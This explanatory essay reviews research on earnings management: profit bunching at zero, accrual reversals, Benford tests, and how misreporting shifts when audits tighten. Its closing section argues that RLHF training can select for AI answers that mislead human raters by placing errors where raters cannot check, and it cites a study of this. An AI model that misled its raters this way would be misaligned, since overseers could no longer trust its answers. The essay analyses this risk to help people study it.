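Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, counted how many companies reported profits of each size. They found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They also found unusually few small decreases from the previous year's profit and unusually many small increases.

Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, repeated the count for 47,847 company-years from 1988 to 2000. They divided each company's profit by its market value at the start of the year and sorted the results into intervals half a percentage point wide. Their figures imply these counts around zero:

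| Profit as a share of market value | Company-years |
|---|---|
| −1.0% to −0.5% | 429 |
| −0.5% to 0 | 368 |
| 0 to 0.5% | 845 |
| 0.5% to 1.0% | 801 |

The usual test assumes that an honest distribution is smooth, so the number of companies in an interval should be close to the average of its two neighbors:

standardized difference = (actual count − average of the neighboring counts) ÷ standard deviation of that difference

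When each interval holds only a small share of the sample, the variance is roughly the actual count plus a quarter of the two neighboring counts combined, and the standard deviation is the square root of that. For the interval just below zero, the expected count is (429 + 845) ÷ 2 = 637, the actual count is 368 and the standard deviation is about 26, so the standardized difference is about −10. For the interval just above zero, it is about +8. Both are far beyond the usual threshold of 2.

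The test does not measure how many companies crossed zero. The expected count of 637 is too high if some of the 845 companies in the interval just above zero belong below it. Dechow and colleagues estimated the number by fitting a straight line and then a curve through the intervals around zero. They concluded that 10 to 15 percent of the 1,646 companies with small profits might have managed their earnings to avoid a loss. A researcher who treats every small profit as manipulated is therefore mostly studying companies that would have reported a small profit anyway.

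Honestly reported profits should be distributed smoothly around zero, because profit depends on many unrelated things, such as, for a furniture maker, the price of oak and the number of cafés that order chairs. There is no reason for these to produce small profits much more often than small losses. But zero matters to the people who read the accounts. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, suggest that a company that avoids a loss can get better terms from suppliers and lenders, lower pay demands from employees and a higher valuation from shareholders. If these benefits are fixed and the cost of adding profit rises with the amount added, managers will erase small losses but not large ones.

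But a smooth distribution of earnings can appear to have a gap. An interval at the peak will contain more companies than the average of its neighbors even if every company reports honestly. Yim used simulations to show that a steep but continuous rise can also look like a gap once a researcher sorts companies into intervals. In his model, the rise is steep because managers save profit in good years and borrow from future years in bad ones, which pulls reported profits toward the target. This is still earnings management, but some of the companies just above the target would have lowered their reported profit to get there.

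People can also aim at zero without touching the accounts. If the workshop is 2 short of breaking even in December, its staff may work two extra Saturdays and sell more chairs. Dechow and colleagues point out that such effort would produce the same gap. Small losses can also disappear because companies turn them into large ones. Lanier (2003) found that managers were more likely to record a write-off when they had little room left to manage earnings and would otherwise have narrowly missed a target. So bunching is good evidence that somebody cared about the target, but not proof that anyone misstated a figure.

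### Did researchers create the gap themselves?

Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 and 2009 that the gap came from how researchers constructed their charts. One objection was that dividing earnings by market value distorts the distribution. Suppose one company earns 1 cent a share when its stock trades at $10, and another loses 1 cent a share when its stock trades at $1. The profit is 0.1 percent of the share price and falls just above zero, while the loss is 1 percent and falls further below zero. If loss-making companies tend to have lower share prices, equal numbers of one-cent profits and losses will look like a shortage of small losses.

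Durtschi and Easton also objected to the choice of companies. Dividing profit by market value at the start of the year excludes companies without a recorded share price, which removes a larger proportion of losses than of profits. They found no clear gap when they used profit in dollars or profit per share. Dechow and colleagues had already seen some of this effect. In their data, companies just above zero outnumbered those just below by 2.30 to 1 when they divided profit by market value, but by only 1.18 to 1 when they used profit per share.

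Burgstahler and Chuk replied that these alternative charts hid a real gap. Durtschi and Easton had used intervals of $100,000 for companies of every size. For the median company in the smallest quarter of the sample, $100,000 was 1.33 percent of market value, probably more than its manager could reasonably add to profit. Most losses in the interval just below zero would then be too large to erase. For the median company in the largest quarter, $100,000 was only 0.005 percent of market value. Its manager could easily move profit across many intervals, which would spread the missing losses too thinly to notice.

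Burgstahler and Chuk therefore used intervals of $20,000, $100,000, $500,000 and $2.5 million for the four size groups, without dividing profits by market value. The gap was statistically significant in the three groups of larger companies. In the smallest group, the peak of the distribution was just above zero, so they called the result inconclusive.

They also checked the objection about share prices. Companies with tiny losses per share had lower share prices than companies with tiny profits only in the lowest quarter of share prices, and within that quarter only among shares that cost less than $1. That quarter accounted for about a tenth of the gap. To test the objection about missing prices, they grouped companies by sales and put the companies without prices back in. The gaps among larger companies remained.

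This is a strong reply, although Burgstahler and Chuk chose the interval widths to match the amounts they thought managers could move. *An alternative approach to detect earnings management* uses a test that needs no choice of interval width and still finds gaps at zero, with and without scaling. Burgstahler and Chuk also found that profit per share bunches at round numbers, with too few companies just below many multiples of 10 cents and too many at or just above them. The jump is particularly clear at $1.00. Low share prices among loss-making companies cannot explain why profits of 99 cents a share are less common than profits of a dollar.

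Other ordinary explanations seem to explain part of the gap. Stock exchanges have often required companies to be profitable before listing, and Dechow and colleagues found a sharper gap among companies listed for two years or less than among those listed for more than twenty. *Evidence that financing decisions contribute to the zero-earnings discontinuity* finds a gap in profit before tax but none in profit before interest. Managers might set borrowing with the profit target in mind, but lenders may also refuse to lend more than a company's profit can support. Interest would then bring many companies' profits close to zero without pushing them below it.

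### The gap has faded

Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the gap disappeared soon after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on financial reporting and auditing, and that it had not returned. Burgstahler and Chuk treat this as further evidence against Durtschi and Easton's view that scaling and missing prices created the gap. If that view were right, something about the scaling or missing prices should have changed in 2002, but Gilliam and colleagues found no such change.

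The Act may not deserve all the credit, because the gap was already shrinking in the 1990s. Dechow and colleagues compared the number of companies that narrowly reached three kinds of target with the number that narrowly missed:

| Target | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero profit | 2.78 | 1.79 | 1.31 |
| Last year's profit per share | 2.06 | 1.67 | 1.24 |
| Analysts' forecast of profit per share | 1.21 | 1.58 | 1.88 |

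Listing rules may explain some of the decline at zero. The New York Stock Exchange began to admit some loss-making companies in 1995, and among its companies the ratio fell from 2.68 before the change to 1.76 afterward. But the ratio at analysts' forecasts rose over the same years, which suggests that managers had started to care more about a different target. (They can also reach that one by persuading analysts to lower their forecasts.)

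*Disappearance of the zero earnings discontinuity* (2022) quotes a later paper by Burgstahler and Chuk that calls earnings management "the most simple and complete explanation" for the evidence as a whole. That seems fair for the years when there was a gap at zero. But if managers now care about another target, the lack of a gap at zero is weak evidence that they have stopped managing earnings.

### Accruals on either side of zero

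If managers used accruals to turn small losses into small profits, companies with earnings just above zero should have higher discretionary accruals than companies just below. Dechow and colleagues tested this with a version of the Jones model that also used last year's accruals and next year's sales growth.

Companies with small profits had average discretionary accruals of 2.2 percent of assets, compared with 1.7 percent for companies with small losses, a difference that was not statistically significant. Discretionary accruals were positive for about 61 percent of companies just above zero and 63 percent of those just below. When Dechow and colleagues kept only companies with negative discretionary accruals, which should have removed many of the manipulators, the ratio at zero rose from 2.30 to 2.45. They concluded that they could not confirm accrual manipulation as the main cause of the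 gap.

They argued that low statistical power was not the whole explanation, because a difference of 0.7 percentage points would have been significant and seemed feasible. Their own estimates make this doubtful. If only 10 to 15 percent of companies with small profits had managed their earnings, each would have had to inflate earnings by 4.7 to 7 percent of assets to raise the group's average by 0.7 points. Turning a small loss into a small profit should usually take much less. If each inflated earnings by 1 percent of assets, the average would rise by only 0.10 to 0.15 points.

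The ratio among companies with negative discretionary accruals has the same weakness. The standard deviation of discretionary accruals was about 11 percent of assets, so manipulation that added 1 percent of assets would rarely turn a negative figure positive, and most manipulators whose figures were negative beforehand would have stayed in the sample.

It is still puzzling that companies on both sides of zero profit had higher discretionary accruals than other companies, whose average was zero. Dechow and colleagues suggest that some companies with small losses may also have tried to raise profit, either to increase bonuses or in the hope of avoiding a loss, before an auditor refused the last adjustment. Their model may also have contributed to the difference, because it still gave lower discretionary accruals to companies with very large losses, which brought down the average for the comparison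 group.

Another method is to subtract discretionary accruals from reported profit and see whether the gap at zero disappears. It did, but it also disappeared when Dechow and colleagues instead subtracted random numbers with the same average and spread, because noise blurs any sharp edge. *An alternative approach to detect earnings management* reports that profit without discretionary accruals has no gap at zero, but that finding needs the same random-number check before it can count as evidence of manipulation.

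Managers may also have used business decisions, rather than accruals, to reach zero. Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* found unusual business activity among companies with small annual profits. After several checks, he judged it more consistent with avoiding losses than with sensible responses to economic conditions. Schøler (2005) studied bunching and discretionary accruals together in Denmark and concluded that managers did use accruals to avoid decreases in profit. The evidence that companies bunch at targets is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which methods they use to reach them.

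### Why inflated profit has to reverse

Suppose the workshop has sales of 100 in each of two years, and 5 of each year's sales goes unpaid. The manager records a bad-debt allowance of 2 instead of 5 in the first year and estimates honestly in the second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit sales | 100 | 100 |
| Costs paid in cash | −60 | −60 |
| Correct allowance for the year's bad debts | −5 | −5 |
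| **Correct profit** | **35** | **35** |
| Effect of the low allowance in year 1 | +3 | −3 |
| **Reported profit** | **38** | **32** |

The 3 missing from the first year's allowance becomes a cost of the second year. More generally, if E is the total overstatement that remains in the accounts at the end of a year:

reported profit = correct profit + E this year − E last year

The manager has to raise E from 3 to 6 to report 38 again in the second year, and to 9 to report it in the third. Even to report the correct profit of 35, the manager has to keep E at 3. An allowance for bad debts cannot fall below zero, so a manager who needs to hide 6 when the correct allowance is 5 has to use another account as well.

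Dechow, Hutton, Kim and Sloan (2012), in *Detecting Earnings Management*, used the reversal of accruals to improve tests based on discretionary accruals. A researcher can estimate how far above or below normal a company's accruals were in the year of suspected manipulation (b) and in the year when the manipulation should reverse (c), then test the difference, b − c. If managers add an amount δ and all of it reverses on schedule, b should be δ and c should be −δ, so the difference is 2δ.

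The difference also contains two years of random variation. If the errors in the two years are independent and equally large, the standard error rises by a factor of √2 while the expected effect doubles, so the expected t-statistic rises by about 41 percent. In the earlier example of manipulation equal to 2 percent of assets, a researcher would need 41 companies instead of 81 for an expected t-statistic of 2.

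This gain depends on knowing when the reversal will happen. If only half the manipulation reverses in the chosen year, the expected t-statistic rises by about 6 percent. If none of it does, the expected t-statistic falls by about 29 percent, because the second year adds only noise. Bad debts usually become clear within about a year, but if a manager overstates the working life of a factory, the reversal may be spread over decades.

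Reversal can also help with the problem of growth. Suppose a model wrongly adds μ to the discretionary accruals of fast-growing companies. If they keep growing at the same rate, the error appears in both years and cancels:

b − c = (δ + μ) − (−δ + μ) = 2δ

This would make it easier to tell whether companies that sell new shares inflate profit or are just growing. But the error doesn't cancel if growth stops. The accruals from the workshop's hotel contract, for example, rise in one year and reverse in the next even though the manager has done nothing wrong.

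### Honest errors reverse too

Every figure in the two-year table would be the same if the workshop's manager had sincerely believed that only 2 of the first year's debts would go unpaid. The later loss of 3 shows that the estimate was wrong, but not whether the manager believed it. Evidence of intent has to come from when the errors occur and who makes them.

Researchers can choose companies with a motive to inflate earnings before looking at their accruals. Honest errors that are equally likely to be high or low will mostly cancel across such a group, so its average accruals should show no reversal. If they are high in the year of the motive and low in the next, ordinary carelessness is a poor explanation. Optimism could still explain the pattern, because a manager who is about to sell shares may believe in the company's prospects more than most managers do.

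Earnings targets can help separate optimism from manipulation. Managers of companies reporting earnings just above zero should be about as optimistic as managers of companies just below, so honest errors shouldn't change abruptly at zero. If the errors that later reverse are clearly larger just above the target, optimism can't easily explain the difference.

Dechow and colleagues' 2003 data allow a rough version of this comparison. The table gives the average change in profit in the following year, as a percentage of market value:

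| | Small profit | Small loss |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | −3.8% | −3.3% |
| Companies with positive discretionary accruals | −5.0% | −4.0% |

Among companies with small profits, those without positive discretionary accruals had a decline of only 2.0 percent, as one would expect if high accruals had temporarily inflated profit at the others. But neither difference between companies with small profits and those with small losses was statistically significant, so the reversal was not clearly tied to the target. Probably so few of these companies had used manipulation to turn a loss into a profit that the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Profit can also fall for reasons unrelated to accruals, so a more precise test would track the particular estimates that proved wrong.

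How a manager responds to a discovered error can be more revealing. An honest manager who learns that last year's allowance was 3 too low has a reason to record a larger one. A manager who learns this and records an allowance even further below the payment records is much harder to excuse. But a manipulator may also stop once the pressure has passed, and then the accounts look like an honest manager's.

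Errors that lower profit also reverse, raising profit in later periods. Yim describes Medicis Pharmaceutical, which misstated the amount it had set aside for product returns. The PCAOB fined Medicis's auditor, Ernst & Young, $2 million over the audits for 2005 to 2007. After correcting its accounts, Medicis said that it had been more profitable over the six restated years than it had first reported, and that independent reviews had found no improper effort to inflate earnings. Yim takes the case as a sign that companies store up profit for later. The pattern fits that explanation, but the reversal alone can't rule out an honest mistake about returns.

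### First digits and Benford's law

Some researchers look for human interference in the digits of the accounts. Many collections of numbers follow Benford's law, under which the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1 percent of numbers should begin with 1 and only 4.6 percent with 9. Steady growth can produce this pattern. A balance that grows by 10 percent a year takes about seven years to get from 100 to 200 but only about one year to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends far more time beginning with 1 than with 9. A researcher can measure the average difference between these expected shares and the actual shares of first digits in a company's accounts.

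*Prevention Is Better Than Cure* explains why a large deviation from Benford's law is poor evidence of misreporting. Any intervention in the figures can change their digits, including a legitimate estimate or a new accounting policy, and an honest adjustment leaves the same digits as a dishonest one that produces the same number. The paper cites Beneish and Vorst's finding that one score based on Benford's law had a false-positive rate of 42.83 percent, and that a score combining such deviations with the F-score had a rate of 58.77 percent.

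The paper instead tracks whether deviations grow from quarter to quarter, on the theory that managers often start with small adjustments within the rules and gradually become more aggressive. On data not used to build it, the model flagged 90.58 percent of misreporting companies a year in advance. But only 36.29 percent of the companies it flagged are known to have gone on to misreport, so the score is better suited to choosing which accounts to examine than to judging a manager's intent.

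## Where misreporting goes when checks are tightened

Patterns in a single set of accounts, whether in the accruals or the first digits, could be signs of manipulation, or could arise because some figures are harder to get right than others. A change in checking can weaken the second explanation. If an auditor starts to examine the workshop's bad debts more closely this December, the guarantee on the chairs is no harder to estimate than it was last December, so an honest manager has no obvious reason to get it more wrong.

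change in errors = change in misreporting + change in honest errors

If an item stays equally hard to estimate, the last term should be close to zero, however large honest errors are in any one year. Suppose half of manipulators move their misstatements when an auditor tightens a check, and one honest company in twenty shows the same movement by accident. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so seeing the movement raises the chance of manipulation from 10 percent to about 53 percent. In the earlier example, finding a misstatement in a hard-to-check account raised it only to 12.5 percent.

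### Displacement, deterrence and better accuracy

Displacement is the movement of misreporting from a place where checks have tightened to one where they have not. Suppose the correct figures are 5 for the workshop's bad debts and 4 for the guarantee, but the manager has recorded only 2 for bad debts. The auditor now starts to obtain a credit report on every café. The manager could respond in several ways:

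| | Before | Displacement | Deterrence | Better accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded for bad debts (correct figure 5) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recorded for the guarantee (correct figure 4) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Overstatement of profit | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Under deterrence, the manager gives up the misstatement because the risk of being caught is too high. Under better accuracy, the manager had guessed wrong, and the credit reports help correct the estimate. The last two columns are identical for one company but should differ across many, because credit reports would also help an honest manager who had recorded 8. Better accuracy therefore removes errors in both directions, while deterrence mainly removes favorable ones.

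A researcher can express displacement as a rate:

displacement rate = increase in misreporting where checks did not change ÷ decrease where they tightened

The rate is 1 in the displacement column and 0 in the two columns to its right. It has to be calculated from amounts or counts, because shares can be misleading. If bad debts and guarantees each contain 20 misstatements and auditors start removing 15 of those in bad debts, the guarantees' share rises from 50 to 80 percent even though no misstatements have moved there.

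### Changing the business instead of the books

Managers can also reach a profit target by changing actual business decisions instead of manipulating the accounts, which is called real earnings management. In a 2005 survey of executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 80 percent said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55.3 percent said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value.

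Overproduction is a less obvious method. Suppose the workshop pays rent of 20 a year, which accountants spread over the chairs it makes. If it makes and sells 100 chairs, all 20 counts as a cost this year. If it makes 125 and sells 100, each chair is assigned 0.16 of the rent, so only 16 counts this year and the other 4 stays in inventory with the unsold chairs. Profit is 4 higher, although the workshop has spent extra on wood and wages for chairs nobody has ordered.

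An auditor could count those chairs and trace every payment without finding a misstatement, as long as the workshop can sell them for more than they cost. A company that switches from manipulating accruals to real earnings management is therefore still managing its earnings, though the misstatements may disappear. Shareholders could still be worse off, because a misleading estimate reverses in later years, while whatever a canceled research project would have produced may be lost for good.

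### Before and after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 is the best-known natural test. *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior* (Wilson, 2006) gives three reasons to expect that the law made accrual management harder and riskier: executives faced more legal liability, auditors became more independent, and the public was more aware of aggressive accounting. The law did much less to stop a manager from canceling an advertising campaign to raise reported earnings.

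*Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007), a draft of a paper published in 2008, compares the two methods in 87,217 company-years from 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. It measures accrual management by the absolute size of discretionary accruals from a modified Jones model, so inflated profits and their later reversals both count.

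For real earnings management, they adapted Roychowdhury's models of normal business activity. Normal discretionary spending, which covers research, advertising and general overheads, depends on the previous year's sales:

DiscExpₜ ÷ Aₜ₋₁ = k₁ × (1 ÷ Aₜ₋₁) + k₂ × (Salesₜ₋₁ ÷ Aₜ₋₁) + εₜ

As in the Jones model, A is total assets and the residual is the abnormal part. The model uses last year's sales because inflating this year's sales would raise the estimate of normal spending and make honest spending look like a cut. Similar regressions give abnormal operating cash flow and abnormal production costs. Overproduction and discounts should raise abnormal production costs. Cohen and colleagues also standardized the three residuals and added them into one measure.

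They then estimated a straight-line trend for each measure and its average departure from that trend in two later periods. All the figures except the combined measure are fractions of opening assets:

| | Trend per year | Departure in 2000–2001 | Departure in 2002–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals, absolute size | +0.003 | +0.027 | −0.015 |
| Abnormal production costs | −0.002 | +0.008 | +0.032 |
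| Abnormal discretionary spending | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.011 |
| Abnormal operating cash flow | −0.003 | −0.007 | +0.007 |
| Combined real measure | −0.005 | +0.033 | +0.041 |

Accrual management peaked in 2000 and 2001, the years of the big accounting scandals, and fell after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Production costs rose above trend and discretionary spending fell below it, as expected if managers had switched to real earnings management. Cohen and colleagues concluded that companies probably switched because real earnings management is harder to detect.

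They also examined companies that narrowly reached a target. Here they kept the sign of discretionary accruals, shown as a percentage of assets:

| Target narrowly reached | Discretionary accruals before the Act | After | Combined real measure before the Act | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero profit | 7.3% | 5.2% | −0.114 | 0.010 |
| Last year's profit | 4.8% | 2.9% | −0.103 | 0.004 |
| Analysts' forecast | 3.2% | 2.4% | −0.087 | −0.034 |

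Discretionary accruals fell and the real measure rose for all three targets. However, the table compares the same kind of company before and after the Act, without subtracting the change at companies that were far from a target. The combined measure also rose above its trend in the full sample, so some of the increase may be unrelated to targets.

### Other causes and faulty measures

The Act applied to American listed companies generally, so there was no similar exempt group to compare them with. Other changes around 2002 could have produced the same results. The scandals made investors, auditors and regulators more alert, so Cohen and colleagues decline to attribute the results to the Act alone.

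Executives' motives also changed. Stock options made up as much as 45 percent of chief executives' and finance chiefs' pay in 2001, when their share peaked. Once the researchers controlled for pay, discretionary accruals in 2000 and 2001 were no longer unusually large. Executives with fewer options have less to gain from a high share price, so some may have stopped inflating accruals even if nobody was checking more closely.

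The absolute size of discretionary accruals also rises when business becomes less predictable. If these accruals are normally distributed around zero, their average absolute size is about 0.80 times their standard deviation. Even if manipulation did not change, a fall in the standard deviation from 15 to 13 percent of assets would reduce the average from 12.0 to 10.4 percent, slightly more than the estimated departure of 1.5 percent after the Act. The researchers still found a fall after controlling for economic growth, but growth in the whole economy only roughly indicates how unpredictable each company's business was.

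A more basic problem is that the combined measure of real earnings management, as the draft describes it, adds its components without reversing any signs. A cut in research spending therefore lowers a total that is supposed to rise with real earnings management. Companies that narrowly reached a target had lower totals than other companies both before and after the Act, although they were supposedly doing more real earnings management. The separate figures for production costs and discretionary spending are easier to interpret.

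Cohen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.163 between discretionary accruals and abnormal discretionary spending. The negative sign means that companies with high discretionary accruals tended to spend unusually little on research, advertising and overheads. If both figures reflect manipulation, these companies were using the two methods together, whereas Cohen and colleagues read the correlation as evidence that companies substituted one for the other.

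The timing also only partly fits the conclusion. The combined measure was already 0.033 above its trend in 2000 and 2001, when accrual management peaked, compared with 0.041 after the Act. Most of the departure from trend therefore came before Congress tightened the rules.

A British comparison of accrual and real-activity models, also titled *Detecting Earnings Management*, tested them by planting manipulation of up to 10 percent of assets in random samples of 500 company-years, drawn from 19,424 between 1991 and 2018. The real-activity models were worse than the accrual models at detecting planted changes in revenue and discretionary spending. The overproduction model was also badly misspecified, which made its power look greater than it was. This weakness affects the Sarbanes–Oxley study's most favorable result, because abnormal production costs rose more than any other single component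 in that study. The British paper warns that studies of switching between methods may be biased because the models differ in what they can detect.

Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, tried to replicate the original study and extend it beyond 2005, with mixed success. They supported many of its conclusions, but found that the time trends depended on some research design choices and that substitution between accrual and real earnings management was weaker after the Act. A shift toward real earnings management after 2002 is still plausible. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* finds that abnormal operating decisions became less informative about future return on assets, as one would expect if managers were making more of them to meet targets. It also finds that the increase in real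 earnings management lowered company value.

### Following managers through the year

Zang (2012), in *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, relied on the order in which managers can act. A manager has to cut research or offer discounts before the year ends but can still change an estimate, such as the bad-debt allowance, afterward.

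Suppose the workshop is 3 short of its profit target in December, and the manager offers discounts to bring forward some of January's sales. If the discounts add only 1 to profit, the manager has to take the other 2 from the allowance. So among companies trying to reach a target, those whose business decisions added less profit than intended should have higher discretionary accruals.

Zang found that managers adjusted accruals according to how much real manipulation they had already achieved, and chose between the two methods based on their relative drawbacks. A summary by her university, HKUST (2013), explains that a company suspected of managing earnings is likely to make more use of one method if it makes little use of the other. One of those drawbacks is being checked. *Is there a trade-off between accrual-based and real earnings management activities* cites earlier research suggesting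 that high-quality auditors restrain accrual management but unintentionally encourage real manipulation.

The events of 2002 are less likely to distort this design's results, because it can compare companies within the same year. Faults in the measures can still distort them, and the British paper lists Zang's study among those whose findings may be biased.

Experiments can vary the checking while holding everything else constant. Chen, Kelly and Salterio asked 171 experienced managers to imagine running a division that would face a less rigorous audit than the year before. The managers then learned how auditors had treated other divisions, and could choose to report aggressively. Smith School of Business' *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest* reports that they manipulated less when auditors elsewhere had begun to seek outside confirmation of managers' claims. Testing more projects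 in the usual way did not alone reduce manipulation.

This is evidence of deterrence. It also suggests that managers respond to how they think auditors work, since their own audit had become lighter. But the managers' jobs were hypothetical and they could not lose them, so the effect in real companies may be much larger or smaller.

### Audits and warning letters in Denmark

Tax authorities can run experiments on real reports because they decide whom to audit. Taxpayers' motive for misreporting is usually the opposite of the one in published accounts, since they gain by reporting less income.

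Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied a representative sample of 42,784 Danish taxpayers in 2007 and 2008 (the exact number and years come from *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by NBER, an American economics institute). In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of the sample and did not audit the other half. In the second, it sent randomly chosen taxpayers in both halves a letter threatening an audit.

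Some income, such as wages, reaches the tax authority through a third party like an employer as well as through the taxpayer. A taxpayer who leaves it out creates a mismatch that a computer can find. A working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* gives an evasion rate of 0.3 percent for this kind of income and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reports. Since third parties reported 95 percent of all income, the overall rate was only about 2 percent:

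0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 37 ≈ 2.1

On these figures, the 5 percent of income without an outside report accounted for nearly nine tenths of the evasion.

The gap between 0.3 and 37 percent is a static pattern, so by itself it doesn't show whether people are cheating or making honest mistakes. An employee can copy a wage from a payslip, but a self-employed plumber has to add up a year of invoices and decide how much of the van counts as a business expense. The plumber would make more mistakes even with no wish to cheat.

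The letters address this objection, because a threat of an audit doesn't make the plumber's accounts any simpler. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters changed self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was already little evasion. The effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. Previous audits had a similar effect on self-reported income, but they are weaker evidence about motive because, unlike the letters, they may have taught taxpayers the rules.

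A letter can still make an honest person more careful. If the errors had been ordinary slips in both directions, more care would have corrected overstatements as well as understatements and left the average roughly unchanged. But a taxpayer who searches harder for forgotten expenses than for forgotten income would make favorable errors without deciding to cheat, and a letter could prompt that taxpayer to look again.

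The experiment shows deterrence more clearly than displacement. An audit can cover the whole return, so the letters left taxpayers no obvious place to move their evasion.

### Revenue notices in Ecuador

When Ecuador's tax authority began to check companies' revenue against outside records, it still had incomplete information about their costs, so companies could misreport those instead. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examined what happened, using data on 88,505 companies. In 24 percent of returns for 2009 and 2010, the declared revenue was below what customers, banks and other third parties had reported.

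In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to companies with such gaps, asking them to amend their returns. The notices covered past years, so companies could respond only by changing what they reported, not their actual sales or spending. The authority gave its calculated revenue figure in the notices for 2009 and 2010, but in those for 2008 it said only that its figure was higher than the company's.

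| | Returns for 2008 | Returns for 2009 | Returns for 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies notified | 3,136 | 2,221 | 2,636 |
| Notice stated the authority's figure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Share that amended | 19% | 11% | 16% |
| Amending companies that matched the figure exactly | 6% | 39% | 35% |
| Revenue added per dollar of gap | $0.36 | $0.92 | $0.93 |
| Costs added per dollar of added revenue | $0.94 | $1.03 | $0.99 |

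The last two rows cover companies that raised their revenue. Most companies did nothing, partly because some emails never arrived and partly because the authority could not prosecute without delivering a notice by hand. Those that responded offset almost all the new revenue with new costs. Over the three rounds, they added 96 cents of costs for each dollar of revenue. With 93 cents of revenue added per dollar of gap in the later rounds, taxable profit rose by about 4 cents per dollar:

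0.93 × (1 − 0.96) ≈ 0.037

Among all companies that amended, average revenue rose by $86,036, costs by $80,184 and tax by only $1,851.

The authority did not choose companies at random, so Carrillo and colleagues compared each company's return before and after its notice. This is more convincing than most before-and-after comparisons because companies rarely amended old returns before the notices. Amendments jumped immediately afterward, but not among companies that received no notice. When the researchers pretended that those companies had received notices, they found no significant change in revenue, costs or tax.

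The displacement rate would be 0.96 if all the added costs were false, but some were probably real. Ecuadorian tax officials look at a company's profit as a share of its revenue when they choose whom to audit. A company that hides half its sales can keep that share from looking suspiciously high or low by hiding some of its costs too. Of the returns that showed tax due, 5 percent declared lower costs than the company's own suppliers had reported, and so gave up legitimate deductions. Once such a company had to report the hidden sales, it would naturally claim the hidden costs as well. If half the added costs were real, the displacement rate would be 0.48.

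Carrillo and colleagues also considered whether the companies had been careless. Of the companies that raised their revenue, 38 percent had originally declared none, and an entire year of business is hard to forget. More than half of all notices concerned gaps above $50,000. If companies had forgotten one branch of the business, its profit rate should have resembled the rate on the rest of the return, but the correlation between the two was −0.01. The companies also favored costs that are hard to verify, such as legal and consulting fees, and the line they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs".

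The choice of cost line is weaker evidence than it looks, since a careless bookkeeper is also more likely to lose track of miscellaneous fees than of timber. The 2008 notices are more informative. A company that rechecked its books in good faith should have found its missing revenue whether or not the authority named a figure. Third-party records were incomplete, so its true revenue was usually at least as high as the authority's number. Yet companies that did not know the number closed only about a third of the gap between it and the revenue they had reported. The 2008 round differed in other ways, including how the authority selected companies, but the simplest explanation is that many companies admitted only as much as they thought the authority could already prove.

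Importers in the Philippines responded to tighter enforcement much as Ecuador's companies did. Carrillo and colleagues cite Yang's 2008 study of Philippine customs, which found that tighter enforcement against one way of avoiding duty led importers to use another.

### Responsiveness without conscious intent

Misreporting moves when checks are tightened, so where it occurs depends on where the checks are. The difficulty of getting the figures right cannot explain this on its own. But checks can change the reported figures without anyone having decided to mislead.

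Tighter checks on one account can make another less accurate by diverting attention from it. If the workshop's bookkeeper spends a week preparing for questions about bad debts, there may be only an afternoon left to estimate the guarantee. Errors in that estimate will grow, though they should fall in both directions unless the bookkeeper also tends to be optimistic.

A manager's sincere belief can also move an error from one estimate to another and keep it favorable. After an auditor corrects the estimate for bad debts, a manager may offset the correction by reducing the guarantee estimate, convinced that the workshop really earned 38 and that some other estimate must therefore have been too cautious. The resulting accounts would be the same as those of a manager who moved the misstatement on purpose.

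A company can also learn which methods get past auditors without anyone there understanding the whole pattern. Suppose its accountants reuse the methods that auditors accepted last year and drop the ones they rejected. If head office also replaces accountants whose figures disappoint, the methods that survive will tend to be those that produce favorable figures where auditors rarely object. Each accountant may believe that the method is standard practice. This selection needs only repeated checking and a reward for favorable figures. A similar test of AI systems, in which researchers change what raters can check, would therefore face the same ambiguity.

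Evidence of what people knew can narrow the possible explanations. A company that declared no revenue and then produced a figure matching the authority's to the dollar is hard to describe as inattentive. An email in which the manager asks where else 3 could come from would be stronger evidence, though a manager who believed the 38 was right might have written it too.

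## How training on human ratings could place an AI system's errors where raters cannot check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems, can select for misleading answers without anyone planning it, much as a company can select for accounting methods that get past its auditors. Developers first train a language model, a system that writes text, to imitate human examples. They then collect people's judgments of its answers and use them to train a second system, the reward model, to predict how a person would judge a new answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted scores more probable.

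Developers use a reward model because having a person read every answer would cost too much, but the model also misses the errors that raters miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three things that a developer might hope are the same: whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with a few minutes to check it thinks it is correct, and how the reward model scores it, which is the only one that training responds to.

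### Ordinary error, lying and scheming

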